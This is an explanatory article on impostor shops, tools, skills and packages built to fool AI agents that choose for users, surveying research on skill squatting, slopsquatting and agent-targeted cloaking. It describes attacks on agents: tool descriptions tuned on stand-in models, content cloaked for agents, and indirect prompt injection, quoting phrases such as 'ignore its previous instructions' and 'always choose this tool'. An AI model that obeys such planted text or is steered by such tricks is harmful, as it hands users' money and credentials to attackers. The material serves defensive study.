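# Impostors that target AI agents choosing on a user's behalf

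## What is an impostor aimed at an AI agent?

An impostor aimed at an AI agent is a shop, software package, tool or web page made to pass for something else so that an AI agent will choose it on a person's behalf. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or installing software. Fake shops and lookalike web addresses existed long before agents, and their makers meant to fool people. Now that people let agents make more of their choices, a fake can succeed by fooling only the agent, even if the user would have spotted it immediately.

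Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of Converse shoes. The brand's own shop is at converse.com, but somebody else owns a copy at converseshop.us.com. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo had counted 65 copies of brand-name shops by mid-November 2026, including this one. Such copies reproduce the brand's logo, product pictures and marketing language. In this hypothetical purchase, the agent searches the web, finds the copy among the results, reads that the right size is in stock at a good price, enters the user's card details and reports that the shoes are on their way.

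An impostor is any item that passes for another party's item or for a genuine item of its kind, so it doesn't have to copy a particular brand. A shop with a made-up name that never ships anything is an impostor, and so is a database tool that does its job but also sends a copy of the records elsewhere.

### Tools, skills and registries

Besides shops and web pages, agents choose among tools that developers make specially for them. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for instance to query a database or send an email. The developer writes a tool description, which explains what the tool does and when to use it, and agents choose tools largely by reading these descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It makes tools easy to publish and install, which Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) point out in *Spoofing the Toolbox* also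 helps attackers.

An agent skill is a package of instructions, and often code, that an agent installs to gain an ability, such as preparing a tax return. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists the usual contents: a specification file named SKILL.md, installation scripts, auxiliary code and configuration files. According to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026), the agent first sees only light metadata, mainly the skill's name and description, and loads the rest when the skill seems relevant. The agent therefore decides whether to open the package based on a few lines of text.

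Developers publish packages, tools and skills in registries, which are public catalogues that people and agents can search. Saha and colleagues report that four skill registries each held between 36,000 and 288,000 skills in May 2026. No user will read through a catalogue that large, which is a good part of the reason for letting an agent search it.

### The four steps of selection

An agent selects an item by resolving a name, retrieving candidates, comparing them and accepting one. An impostor can enter at any of these steps.

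Resolving a name means turning the user's words ("Converse", "the Discord beta") into an exact web address or package name. An attacker can register a wrong one in advance, which is called squatting, or typosquatting if the registered name is a misspelling or close variant of a known one. Language models add a new source of wrong names because they sometimes produce a hallucinated name, one that is incorrect or does not exist until an attacker registers it. Some names no longer have a correct address. The retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has its own website, and *PSA* (Jacobs, 2026) describes clones with names like "russellandbromleylondon" appearing in its place.

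If the agent cannot choose by name alone, it retrieves candidates from a search engine or a registry. Attackers can buy a place in the search results. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop posing as the supermarket chain ALDI, which held the top sponsored slot in a Google search for a television on wheels, a product the real chain does not sell. Attackers can also raise an item's rank by changing its description. Many registries convert the query and each description into lists of numbers and rank items by how close their lists are to the query's, so a few well-chosen words can move an item up. Saha and colleagues added about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) to each of 100 real skills and ranked each altered skill against twenty leading skills in its category. The altered skills ranked in the top ten 80% of the time, compared with about half the time by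 chance.

The agent then compares the options it has found by price, reviews, ratings and description, and the attacker controls at least the description. Saha and colleagues had four models choose between two copies of the same skill, one with its original description and one with a reworded description. The models chose the reworded version in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen on function alone.

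Accepting is the step where the agent pays, installs or makes the call. To test this step by itself, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and started agents on them without a search, using six models. The agents went through with the payment, disclosure or other final action on 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. When the researchers instead asked the agents whether each site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams. The two experiments used different instructions, so the results do not prove that an agent recognised a given fraud at the moment it paid. They do suggest that much of the failure at this step comes from agents not checking whether a site is legitimate.

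Not every choice passes through all four steps. An agent that installs a package by its exact name skips retrieval and comparison, so whether it gets the right package depends entirely on whether the name was right.

### What changes when the chooser is a machine

People judge a shop partly by how it looks, while agents rely much more on text and page code, although many now receive pictures too. At each step, the agents in Wu and colleagues' tests got a screenshot, the page's address, and a plain list of its text and controls. Other agents read the underlying code, which can contain text that human visitors don't see, in comments, captions attached to images, or zero-width characters. Agents also seem to rely less on some of the cues that people use. Spokeo's co-founder tells shoppers to look at the web address first, but hiding it from the agents raised the rate of deception by only about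 two percentage points.

Every copy of an agent shares the same flaws. Human shoppers are suspicious in different ways, but people using the same model rely on much the same habits of suspicion, so a description that leads the model to choose an impostor once will tend to do so again for the next user with a similar request. Different models can still make different choices. On 105 of the tasks in *ScamWorld*, agents running on different models raised the same main concern about a site and then made opposite decisions.

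The attacker can also practise in private, on a copy of the agent's model or on a stand-in. Someone who cheats people learns from live attempts, and each failure may end in a complaint. Dai and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the victim's agent. The attacker gives a stand-in model a request along with the genuine tool, the fake and several others, and records which tool it picks. A second model rewrites the fake's description based on the result, and the cycle repeats. The resulting descriptions also led models that weren't used in this process to pick the fake.

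Finally, the user may never see the options that the agent rejected, or even the page behind the one it accepted. Website owners have long shown search engines one page and visitors another, but Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, observe that the person who clicked through saw the visitors' page. An agent's user gets only the answer. When the agent uses a tool, even the agent sees only the message that the tool returns and cannot check what else the tool did. Many MCP programs ask the user to confirm a call and display the chosen tool's description. This exposes a crude fake, but it doesn't show the user the genuine tool that the agent passed over.

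### Three grades of impostor

Impostors differ in how far their makers had agents in mind, and three names are useful for the differences.

A *human-facing fake* is made for people but also reaches agents. Its maker needs no knowledge of AI. Examples include the Converse copy and the sites in *ScamWorld*, which come from reports by victims, watchdogs and authorities. Fake shops already online belong to this grade, so agents will encounter them even if nobody is targeting agents.

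An *agent-tuned fake* has a name, description or code that its maker has adjusted to get an agent to choose it. People who look at it may find nothing odd. In a user study by Dai and colleagues, participants could not tell the optimised tool descriptions from genuine ones.

An *agent-only fake* appears only to agents. It relies on cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes the signals a site can use to tell visitors apart, including the name the visiting software declares, its network address, and whether it runs the scripts on the page. A user who opens the same link to check on the agent sees a harmless page.

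There is little real-world evidence of fakes shown only to AI agents. Chen and colleagues compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to visitors that identified themselves as AI systems with what the same sites sent to an ordinary browser. Only four sites gave the AI visitors text addressed to AI systems that the browser did not get. Three of them offered technical documentation or an introduction to it. The fourth, a major news publisher, served a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, which is hidden advertising rather than impersonation. These results are reassuring about established sites but less informative about fraud, since a throwaway shop that lasts a few weeks would rarely appear in a ranking of popular websites.

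### Cases at the boundary

An impostor misrepresents either who is behind an item or what kind of thing the item is. A seller who rewrites product descriptions so that agents will pick them more often uses the same technique as the maker of an agent-tuned fake, but is not an impostor if the name and the goods are the seller's own. Chen and colleagues found about 70 sites whose owners already use llms.txt, a public file meant for language models, to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. These directions shifted the answers of every model tested. This is arguably manipulative, but a customer who follows the recommendation still ends up with the company named in it.

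A genuine tool that turns malicious after approval is harder to classify. Dai and colleagues note that an attacker can update a previously harmless tool without explicitly notifying the user, and *Securing the AI Agent* lists silent updates among the risks of skills. The agent chose correctly when it selected the tool, so comparing candidates more carefully would not have helped. After the update, though, the tool is an impostor because it passes for the version the user approved, and only checks made after selection can catch it.

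An impostor differs from prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection is called *indirect* when the text sits in outside content such as a web page. *A Whole New World* gives the example of a line in a page's code that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. A genuine recipe page could contain a hidden sentence telling any visiting agent to forward the user's email. The page doesn't have to imitate anything, because the attack works when the model obeys the text. An impostor works when the model mistakes one thing for another, and a plausible name, description and price may be enough to cause that mistake.

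An impostor can also include commands to the agent, as in a lookalike tool whose description includes the words "always choose this tool". Dai and colleagues report that existing detectors easily catch descriptions containing such commands. Those detectors have little to find, however, in a fake whose description merely reads well.

### The attacker's return

Whether an impostor is worth making depends on four quantities:

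**expected return per request = chance of being encountered × chance of being chosen × chance of going unnoticed × gain**

Each chance applies only if the previous step has succeeded. The second is the chance that the agent chooses the fake once it is among the candidates, and the third is the chance that nobody notices in time to stop or reverse the loss. The gain might be the price of a pair of shoes or whatever a stolen password sells for.

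In an invented example, a cloned shoe shop appears in 5% of requests for the brand, and the agent buys from it in 20% of those cases. Half the purchases go unnoticed until the money is gone, and each is worth $80. The shop's average return is therefore 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 × $80, or $0.40 per request. It would make $40,000 over 100,000 requests, and if it cost $500 to set up, it would break even after 1,250 requests.

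If the attacker tunes the shop's text to agents and raises the chance of being chosen from 20% to 60%, the return triples to $1.20 per request. Cloaking, which here means showing human visitors a harmless page, can raise the chance of going unnoticed. If it raised that chance from 50% to 90%, the tuned shop would return $2.16 per request. Squatting and paid advertisements can raise the chance of being encountered. A large gain can also make up for rare encounters. A malicious tool that comes up in one request in a thousand, is chosen half the time, goes unnoticed in 80% of cases and steals credentials worth $2,000 returns $0.80 per request, twice as much as the original shop.

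Measurements of the first two factors are only beginning to appear. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the brand-protection firm Podqi in which risky shops appeared in 4% to 15% of three chatbots' answers, and 57% of those answers recommended the shop. Putting these percentages straight into the formula would overstate an attacker's return, because they count all risky sites together while an attacker earns only from their own, and because the user still has to act on the recommendation.

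## What did lookalike web addresses, software packages and voice skills show?

Squatters made money from wrong names long before language models could produce them. They began with web addresses in the 1990s and later moved to software packages and apps for voice assistants. People usually made the mistake with addresses and packages, but a voice assistant could open the wrong app even when the user said the right name.

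### Web addresses

A browser goes to whatever address it receives. Someone who hits the wrong key and types vacebook.com gets the page of whoever owns vacebook.com. To find out how many such addresses were in use, Agten, Joosen and colleagues (2015), in *Seven Months’ Worth of Mistakes*, took the 500 most popular websites and generated misspellings of each with five rules. For www.example.com, the rules give:

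- a missing dot after "www" (wwwexample.com)
- a missing letter (exmple.com)
- two neighbouring letters swapped (examlpe.com)
- a letter replaced by one next to it on the keyboard (ezample.com)
- a letter typed twice (exaample.com)

This produced 28,179 addresses. From April to October 2013, a program tried every address daily and saved whatever page it found. The researchers grouped the 3.4 million saved pages by appearance, then labelled the groups by hand, which took about two and a half months of one person's work. Of the addresses, 17,172 led to a live page at some point, and 13,526 of those hosted malicious content on at least one day. For 477 of the 500 popular sites, at least one misspelled address stayed malicious for a week or more.

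"Malicious" here includes any page set up to profit deceptively from a typing error. About half of the collected pages showed only advertisements. Another 7% abused affiliate programmes, in which a shop pays a commission to websites that send it customers. For instance, people who typed ma5ch.com reached match.com, but the squatter had added an affiliate code on the way, so the dating site paid for a visitor who was already trying to reach it. About 5% of pages sent visitors to a competitor or an unrelated business. Only 2.4% were outright scams, such as a page at outube.com that offered a "software update" containing malware.

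Most squatters therefore earned very little per visit, but they could keep going because an address costs little and people keep mistyping. An address can also become more dangerous without warning. One misspelling of YouTube switched between advertisements, affiliate abuse and scams from one visit to the next. Three banks in the sample each had more than 40 malicious misspellings. Agten and colleagues found no pages there that imitated the banks, but nothing prevented the owners from putting one up.

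Squatters were also selective, registering a larger share of the missing-dot addresses than of any other kind, and less than 40% of the possible wrong-key addresses. Companies that registered misspellings of their own names to keep squatters out favoured the five kinds in the same order, so both sides seem to have had a similar idea of which mistakes people make most. But 344 of the 500 sites had no such protective registrations.

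The five rules leave out a popular trick that security researchers call combosquatting, which is to spell the brand correctly and add a word. The fake Converse shop at converseshop.us.com, for example, fools people who see the address in a search result or a message and find it believable, rather than people who mistype the real one. Much the same thing happened with software packages.

### Software packages

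Installing the wrong package is usually worse than opening the wrong page, because many package managers run the package's code during installation. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) explains that they also accept whatever name the developer types. Anyone who asks for "reqeusts" instead of the popular Python package "requests" gets the code of whoever registered the misspelled name. The wrong name may come from the developer, a tutorial they copied from, or a language model that made it up.

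Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested this for his bachelor's thesis. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes how he uploaded some 200 packages with wrong names to three registries: PyPI for Python, RubyGems for Ruby and npm for JavaScript. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, algorithms generated 166 of the names by listing close misspellings. Each package contained a small program that reported the installation to Tschacher and warned the user about the likely mistake.

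Over roughly two months, reports came in from more than 17,000 internet addresses, 15,221 of them for the Python packages. Some came from American government and military networks. In 43% of cases the installer had administrator rights, so a real attacker could have taken over the whole machine. (Tschacher's blog post *What other package managers are vulnerable to typo squatting attacks?* (2016) puts the share at 50%.) Each address doesn't necessarily represent a different person. About a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a named host belonged to Amazon's cloud service, so some of the installations may have come from automated scripts repeating a mistake that somebody had made once.

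In the experiment's second phase, Tschacher used mistakes that people had already made instead of guessing new ones. On Linux and similar systems, the reporting program searched the user's command history for other wrong names that the user had tried to install. Some were shortened names, such as "scikit" for "scikit-learn". Others belonged to well-known tools that weren't in the registry, or to modules that already come with Python, such as "urllib2". Tschacher registered some of these names and got many more installations.

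Many of the harvested names came from users who were wrong about what the package was called, rather than from typing errors. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) examined how common this confusion is in real attacks. They collected 1,232 documented cases in which a package's name misled developers or could have done so. Five researchers labelled the same samples independently, compared their labels and revised the categories until they agreed almost completely. Most of the 13 resulting categories have little to do with typing errors.

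| What the attacker changed | Genuine name | Confusing name |
|---|---|---|
| Added a prefix | dateutil | python3-dateutil |
| Reordered the parts | python-nmap | nmap-python |
| Removed a separator | active-support | activesupport |
| Dropped the marker of the owner | @cicada/render | cicada-render |
| Used a word with the same meaning | electron-native-notify | electron-native-notification |
| Used a different familiar word | discord.js | discord.app |
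| Used a letter that looks similar | django | diango |
| Made a one-step typing error | express | experss |

The number of cases in each category is weak evidence of what attackers prefer, because a single campaign against RubyGems accounts for 722 of the 1,232 cases, all made by changing separators, and the collection contains only attacks that somebody caught and reported. Other counts show a similar pattern, though. Meyers and Tozer's *Bewear Python Typosquatting Is About More Than Typos* separates misspellings from other confusions in attacks on PyPI from 2017 to 2020. The Linux news site LWN reports that in 17 of the 24 other confusions, the fake name was at least three single-character changes away from the real one, so a filter that looks for names one or two changes apart would miss all 17. More recently, the software security company Sonatype examined 4,309 malicious packages. Infosecurity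 Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation* reports that only 9% relied on misspellings, while the other 91% had names that sounded like plausible plugins, configuration files or helpers.

A similar name doesn't prove an attack. Someone registered "loadsh", a misspelling of the JavaScript package "lodash", to stop an attacker from getting it. Neupane and colleagues ran their detection rules on all of npm and showed people a sample of the matches from the best rules. The people rated 77% of the sample as at least potentially confusing, but only 18% as highly confusing.

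AI agents seldom misspell names, so having them install packages would nearly end squatting that relies on typos. It would not stop squatting that uses plausible names like "python3-dateutil", which catches anyone who knows roughly what the package does but not exactly what it is called. An agent can easily be in that position. Squatting has already spread to AI models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models, attackers publish models under names that mimic famous ones, according to *TypoSmart* (2025).

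### How a spoken request opens a voice skill

Voice assistants took the typing away. A voice skill is a third-party app for an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, and the user opens it by saying its name. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) use the example of a person ordering a car from the ride service Lyft:

1. The user says "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride". "Alexa" wakes the device, "ask" signals that a skill's name is coming, and "Lyft" is the skill's invocation name, the name that opens it.
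2. The speaker sends the recording to Amazon's servers.
3. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
4. Amazon's software looks for an invocation name in the text and picks a skill that has it.
5. It sends the request to a server that the skill's developer controls.
6. The developer's server sends back a reply, and Alexa reads it aloud.

Until April 2017, users had to add a voice skill to their account before using it, much as they would install an app on a phone. After that, they only had to say its name. The assistant resolved the name and accepted the result in one step, so users never saw a list of candidates and had no chance to notice an odd spelling.

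A squatter can exploit the third step, where the software may mistake one word for another, or the matching rule in the fourth. In the fifth step, the skill's code runs on a machine that Amazon doesn't operate, so the developer keeps control of the code. In the last step, every skill can speak in Alexa's own voice, which makes a fake hard to detect by ear.

### Mishearings that repeat

An attacker who registers one misheard version of a name will catch few users if the software mishears the name differently each time. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, therefore measured both how often Alexa misheard a word and how often it made the same mistake. They used 11,460 recordings of 188 English words, spoken by 60 people from six dialect regions of the United States, and played each recording to Alexa 50 times.

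Alexa got the word right 68.9% of the time. The errors varied greatly from word to word. It almost always understood "good", but transcribed "boil" wrongly every time, and 94.3% of those errors were the surname "Boyle". The share of requests that an attacker could hope to catch with one registered name is roughly:

**chance of a mishearing × share of mishearings that produce that name**

For "boil" this comes to 1.00 × 0.943, or about 94%. "Unadvised" was also hard for Alexa, but Alexa turned it into 147 different wrong versions, so registering any one of them would achieve little. The researchers called an error systematic when both numbers in the formula were above 50%, so that a single wrong word accounted for more than a quarter of all attempts. Of the 188 words, 24 met this standard. Eight of them had a twin with the same pronunciation, such as "sail" and "sale". Ten differed from the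 wrong word by a single speech sound, such as "wet" and "what". Alexa split two others into separate words, and most of the remaining four had no obvious explanation.

Kumar and colleagues identified systematic errors using half the speakers, then used the other half to test whether these errors would open the wrong skill. For each of 27 errors, they built one skill with the right name and another with the wrong one. The wrong skill opened at least once in 25 of the 27 pairs.

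Opening at least once is a low bar, but in 18 pairs the wrong skill opened on more than half of the requests, and "Call" opened every time somebody asked for "Coal". In seven pairs it opened on between 3% and 27% of requests. "Boyle", which had looked most likely to work, never opened when a speaker asked for "Boil", and the researchers couldn't explain why. The formula is therefore a good way to find candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that any one of them will work. The researchers also tested the skills in a private developer environment, where they didn't have to compete with the thousands in the public store.

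An attacker can predict some of Alexa's errors without recordings of every name. Alexa's confusion of "luck" with "lock" suggests that it may also turn "duck" into "dock". Kumar and colleagues used such sound patterns to predict errors for 12,869 words they had not used before, and were right for 3,606. They also found 11 words that an attacker could squat to target speakers from only one dialect region. They call such targeting *spear skill squatting*, after the spear phishing emails that criminals write for chosen victims.

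An impostor voice skill can steal a password as well as give a wrong answer. In their 2019 article, Kumar and colleagues describe American Express's Alexa skill, which customers opened by saying "Amex". When a skill called "Am X" also existed, Alexa opened it instead in every test. The real skill sent a sign-in page to the customer's phone, and a fake could send a nearly identical page to collect the password.

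The researchers searched Alexa's public store for pairs of skills that Alexa was likely to confuse and found 381. Eight were suspicious enough to examine more closely, but there was no clear evidence that anyone had squatted on another skill's name on purpose. One fan of the band Phish tried to open "Phish Geek" but got facts about fish instead, such as "Some fish have fangs!", and complained in a review.

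### Names that fit the request too well

Alexa could also open the wrong skill when it had recognized every word correctly. Zhang, Mi and colleagues found that when several skill names matched a request, both Alexa and Google Assistant chose the longest (*Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, 2018). This rule helps a user who asks for "funny cat facts" get that skill rather than one called "cat facts". But if an attacker has published a skill named "Capital One Please", saying "open Capital One please" will open it instead of the bank's skill.

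Zhang and colleagues surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. More than 85% said they would use natural phrases rather than the bare command, and "please" was the most common addition. About 28% remembered opening a skill they hadn't wanted.

The researchers then picked ten skills from each company's store and built imitations with an extra word in the name. On Alexa, the versions with "please", "app" and "the" captured the request for all ten skills, and the version with "my" did so for seven. On Google Assistant, only "app" worked until the researchers changed the spelling of the other words. The versions with "plese" and "mai" then captured all ten requests. Google's filter evidently checked how names were spelled, so it missed misspellings that sounded the same as the original words.

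Zhang and colleagues also tested similar-sounding names, independently of Kumar and colleagues. They used computer voices to play 100 skill names from each store to the assistants, and noted which names were transcribed wrongly every time. They then gave each attack skill the wrong transcription as its name, such as "intra Matic opener" for "entrematic opener". On Alexa, 10 of 17 attack skills opened when Amazon's computer voice spoke the original name, and 12 of 17 when Google's did. Google Assistant transcribed fewer names wrongly, but attacks on those names succeeded about as often.

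These were laboratory tests, so the team also published skills for real users. They chose a popular skill that played soothing noises, which users opened by saying "sleep sounds", and released four harmless imitations with names such as "sleep sounds please". For comparison, they released a fifth skill, "incredible fast sleep", which people were unlikely to open by accident. Over three weeks, "sleep sounds please" drew 325 users and the comparison skill 200. Users of "sleep sounds please" were about ten times as likely to quit immediately as users of the comparison skill, and they made twice as many requests that the skill didn't recognize. Across the imitations, more than a fifth of such requests were for noises that only the popular skill offered. Nobody asked the users what they had wanted, but this pattern is hard to explain unless many had opened the wrong skill.

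One imitation had exactly the same name as the popular skill and drew only 109 users. An exact copy shares requests for that name with the original and any other copies, whereas a skill with a longer name gets every request that contains the extra word.

### Skills that pretend to leave

Once a malicious skill is running, it can impersonate other skills, which Zhang and colleagues call *voice masquerading*. The attack exploits users' mistaken beliefs about the assistant. About a quarter of survey respondents had tried to open a second skill while still talking to the first. Neither assistant allowed this, and the request went to the skill already running. A malicious skill that receives "open Capital One" can say that it is opening Capital One and then ask for the account details itself.

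A skill can also fake its own exit. On Alexa, the command "stop" went to the skill, which was supposed to shut itself down. Only "exit" made Alexa end the skill by force, but 91% of Alexa users in the survey said "stop" and 14% said "exit". A malicious skill can answer "Goodbye", play a silent recording and keep listening. The researchers' version could stay alive for more than three minutes on Alexa and more than six on Google Assistant, and for longer if anyone in the room kept talking. The speaker's light would show that something was still running, but most users judged whether a skill had ended by what they heard.

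To guard against such tricks, Google Assistant announced each new skill with a set phrase and a special chime. Users couldn't rely on these signals to know which skill was speaking, because any skill could reproduce them. The researchers recorded both and played them from their own skill, and the participants in their study didn't notice the difference.

In the live test, users tried to switch to another skill in 52 of 9,582 requests and to stop or cancel in 485. Each attempt was an opportunity for masquerading, which the researchers didn't take. Few requests offer such an opportunity, especially attempts to switch, but a popular skill receives many requests. The team also built a detector that compares a skill's replies with the assistant's own phrases and checks whether the user's words make sense for the skill that is running. It caught all 25 attacks they staged, but they had written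 those attacks themselves.

### What Amazon's store let through

Both research teams had shown that squatting could work. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) investigated whether criminals were actually doing it. In January 2020 they collected the public listings of 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. They also submitted their own skills to see what Amazon would approve.

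Invocation names were not unique. In the American store, 9,948 skills shared theirs with at least one other skill, and 81 used "space facts". Amazon didn't disclose how Alexa chose among them. When Lentzsch and colleagues tested pairs with the same name, Alexa was much more likely to open the skill with more user ratings. Attackers may not be able to win by adding ratings, though, because when the researchers published two skills under one name and asked volunteers to rate the one that Alexa wasn't opening, Alexa's choice didn't change. The ratings may result from Alexa's choice rather than cause it, since a skill that Alexa opens automatically also appears in the user's phone app, where it is easy to rate. In the experiment with two published skills, Alexa kept opening the newer one, which also asked users which country they lived in.

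The developer's name on a listing did not reliably show who had made a voice skill. Lentzsch and colleagues opened developer accounts as "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings", and Amazon published their skills under those names, objecting only to "Philips". The researchers attributed the inconsistency to manual checks, in which one reviewer happened to notice what the others had missed.

Amazon's approval also covered only what a skill did when it was reviewed. The researchers submitted a trip planner that could accept a phone number but never asked for one. After Amazon approved it, they changed the code on their own server, which did not trigger a new review. The skill then asked users for their phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary.

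Despite these gaps, Lentzsch and colleagues found no systematic malicious abuse among the 85 possible cases of squatting they identified in the American store. They had compared the names by sound and removed the pairs that a person would easily tell apart. Some developers had squatted on their own skills, publishing the same skill as "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal" so that Alexa would find it under either spelling.

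This is the best evidence that the danger was mostly potential, but it has limits. The researchers note that Amazon may already have tightened its checks in response to the earlier studies. Their search also kept only names that sounded almost identical, so it would probably have missed longer names of the "Capital One Please" type. Zhang and colleagues had found one such skill in 2017, "me a dog fact", whose name makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" and want the popular skill "dog fact". Public listings also can't show what a developer's server does with the answers it collects.

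Amazon denied that its customers were at risk. A spokesperson told Threatpost (2021) that the company reviews the security of every skill before approval, monitors live skills for malicious behaviour, and blocks or quickly deactivates any it identifies as malicious. That account is consistent with the lack of large-scale abuse, but it doesn't explain how a stranger could publish a skill under Microsoft's name.

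A simpler reason for the shortage of criminals may be that most skills were not worth squatting. Many of the easiest ones to squat offered cat facts or sleep sounds. In the formula for the attacker's return, the chances of being encountered and chosen were high, but the gain was close to zero for most skills.

### Working out which skill the user meant

*SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why forbidding names that sound alike would not be enough. Thousands of skills share a name for innocent reasons, and it's unclear which of them Amazon should remove. A strict rule would also reward whoever registers first, so a stranger could take "Fitbit" and demand money from the fitness company. Amazon's reviewers also couldn't always tell such names apart. When the researchers submitted a skill called "PhitBit" for approval (without ever releasing it), the reviewers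 once reported that it didn't work, because Alexa had opened the real Fitbit skill instead, but they later approved it.

Hooda and colleagues instead tried to work out which skill each user wanted. Their program, SkillFence, is a browser extension supported by a server, and it relies on the fact that people who use a company's skill have usually used its website or phone app first. It works in three steps:

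1. It looks at which websites the user visits and which Android apps the user has installed. Somebody who often visits Fitbit's website probably means Fitbit.
2. It searches the company's own website for a link to an Alexa skill. An impostor can copy the name, the description and even the privacy policy of the real skill, but can't place a link on Fitbit's website without breaking into it.
3. It enables the linked skill in the user's Alexa account and disables the ones that sound like it. The researchers' tests confirmed that Alexa then opens the enabled skill.

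Using data from 116 users, SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills that a user would need. In live tests of the skills it had selected, the number of times the wrong skill opened fell from 17 to zero. SkillFence accepted 19.83% of the skills it should have rejected, a measure called the false acceptance rate. If the program accepts weaker signs that a user knows a company, it will protect more of the skills people need but also approve more that they don't. A wrongly approved skill isn't necessarily malicious, but it makes some confusion possible again.

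SkillFence also can't help much when it has no online record to work from. A user who has just heard about a company has no history with it, and a hobbyist's skill about sloths may have no website. To work well, the program needs access to much of a person's online activity, which some users may mind more than occasionally getting the wrong skill.

### From voice skills to AI agents

The most important lesson for AI agents is that attackers can predict wrong names and register them in advance. Tschacher collected wrong names from command histories, and Kumar and colleagues found them by playing recordings to Alexa thousands of times. Neither had to break into a registry or a speech system. Anyone who can repeatedly ask a language model the same question can look for wrong names in the same way. Users of the same model are exposed to the same errors, so one registered name can reach many of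 them.

The weaknesses of Amazon's voice skill store, such as code that changes after approval and company names that nobody has checked, also apply to AI agents. SkillFence got around unreliable names by relying on a link from the company's own website, an approach that doesn't depend on voice.

But a voice user who named a skill, as in "open Fitbit", had a particular one in mind, and SkillFence could look for it in the user's habits. (Both assistants could also pick a skill for a request that named none, such as a question about the weather, but the squatting studies concentrated on requests by name.) People often give an agent only a purpose, such as finding a tool that can search a database. They may never have heard of any such tool, in which case their browsing history can't show which one they prefer. A fake then only has to appear to be the best tool for the job.

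## What happens when an agent guesses a name that an attacker has registered?

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clone librepods", which means copying that project's code onto the computer. Librepods lets Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices, and its code is on GitHub, a website where developers share software. A GitHub address includes the owner's username as well as the project's name, and the owner of librepods is kavishdevar. Few users remember the username, so the agent has to supply it. If the agent doesn't know the username and doesn't look it up, it guesses, and whoever has registered the guessed name controls the code the user gets.

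Language models guess names readily because they write them as they write all text, by predicting what is likely to come next. This process doesn't check names against GitHub or a package registry. A model usually gets a name right if it appeared often in the training data. Otherwise, the model still produces a plausible name, often from familiar parts. The security company Aikido describes one such name, "react-codeshift", which a model apparently made by combining the names of two real JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

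### Invented package names

Researchers first measured these errors in ordinary generated code. They call an invented package name a *package hallucination*. *Slopsquatting* is registering such a name to catch the people and agents who try to install it. In an example from *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a model recommends a nonexistent package for protecting passwords, and an attacker registers the name to steal the passwords.

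Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Some tasks were real questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared these names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

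Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models produced 205,474 different invented names. As with misheard voice skills, only recurring errors are useful to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Making a model's answers less random won't remove these recurring errors, because the invented name is often the model's most probable answer.

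The invented names also differ from typing errors. Only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real package, and almost half were at least six changes away. A filter built to catch typosquatting would miss most of them.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between the two kinds in 2024 had closed, at least among leading models. These rates may be slightly too low, since the prompts had been public for over a year and could have been in the models' training data.

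How often models invent names also depends heavily on the prompt. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to draw out invented names.

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names were each invented by only one model, so an attacker who registered such a name would reach only that model's users. But in Churilov's tests, 104 of the 2,282 invented names came from all five models. Registering one of those 104 names could reach customers of four AI companies, although the registries' rules block some of them.

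### Have attackers registered them?

In November 2026, about six months after collecting the answers, Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, were registered. At least one of the 25 had contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

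Churilov was able to test whether publishing such names attracts squatters because the list of names shared by all the models had been publicly accessible by mistake since April 30. By November, somebody had registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 names that had stayed private, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the test was too small to detect anything less than a roughly tenfold increase.

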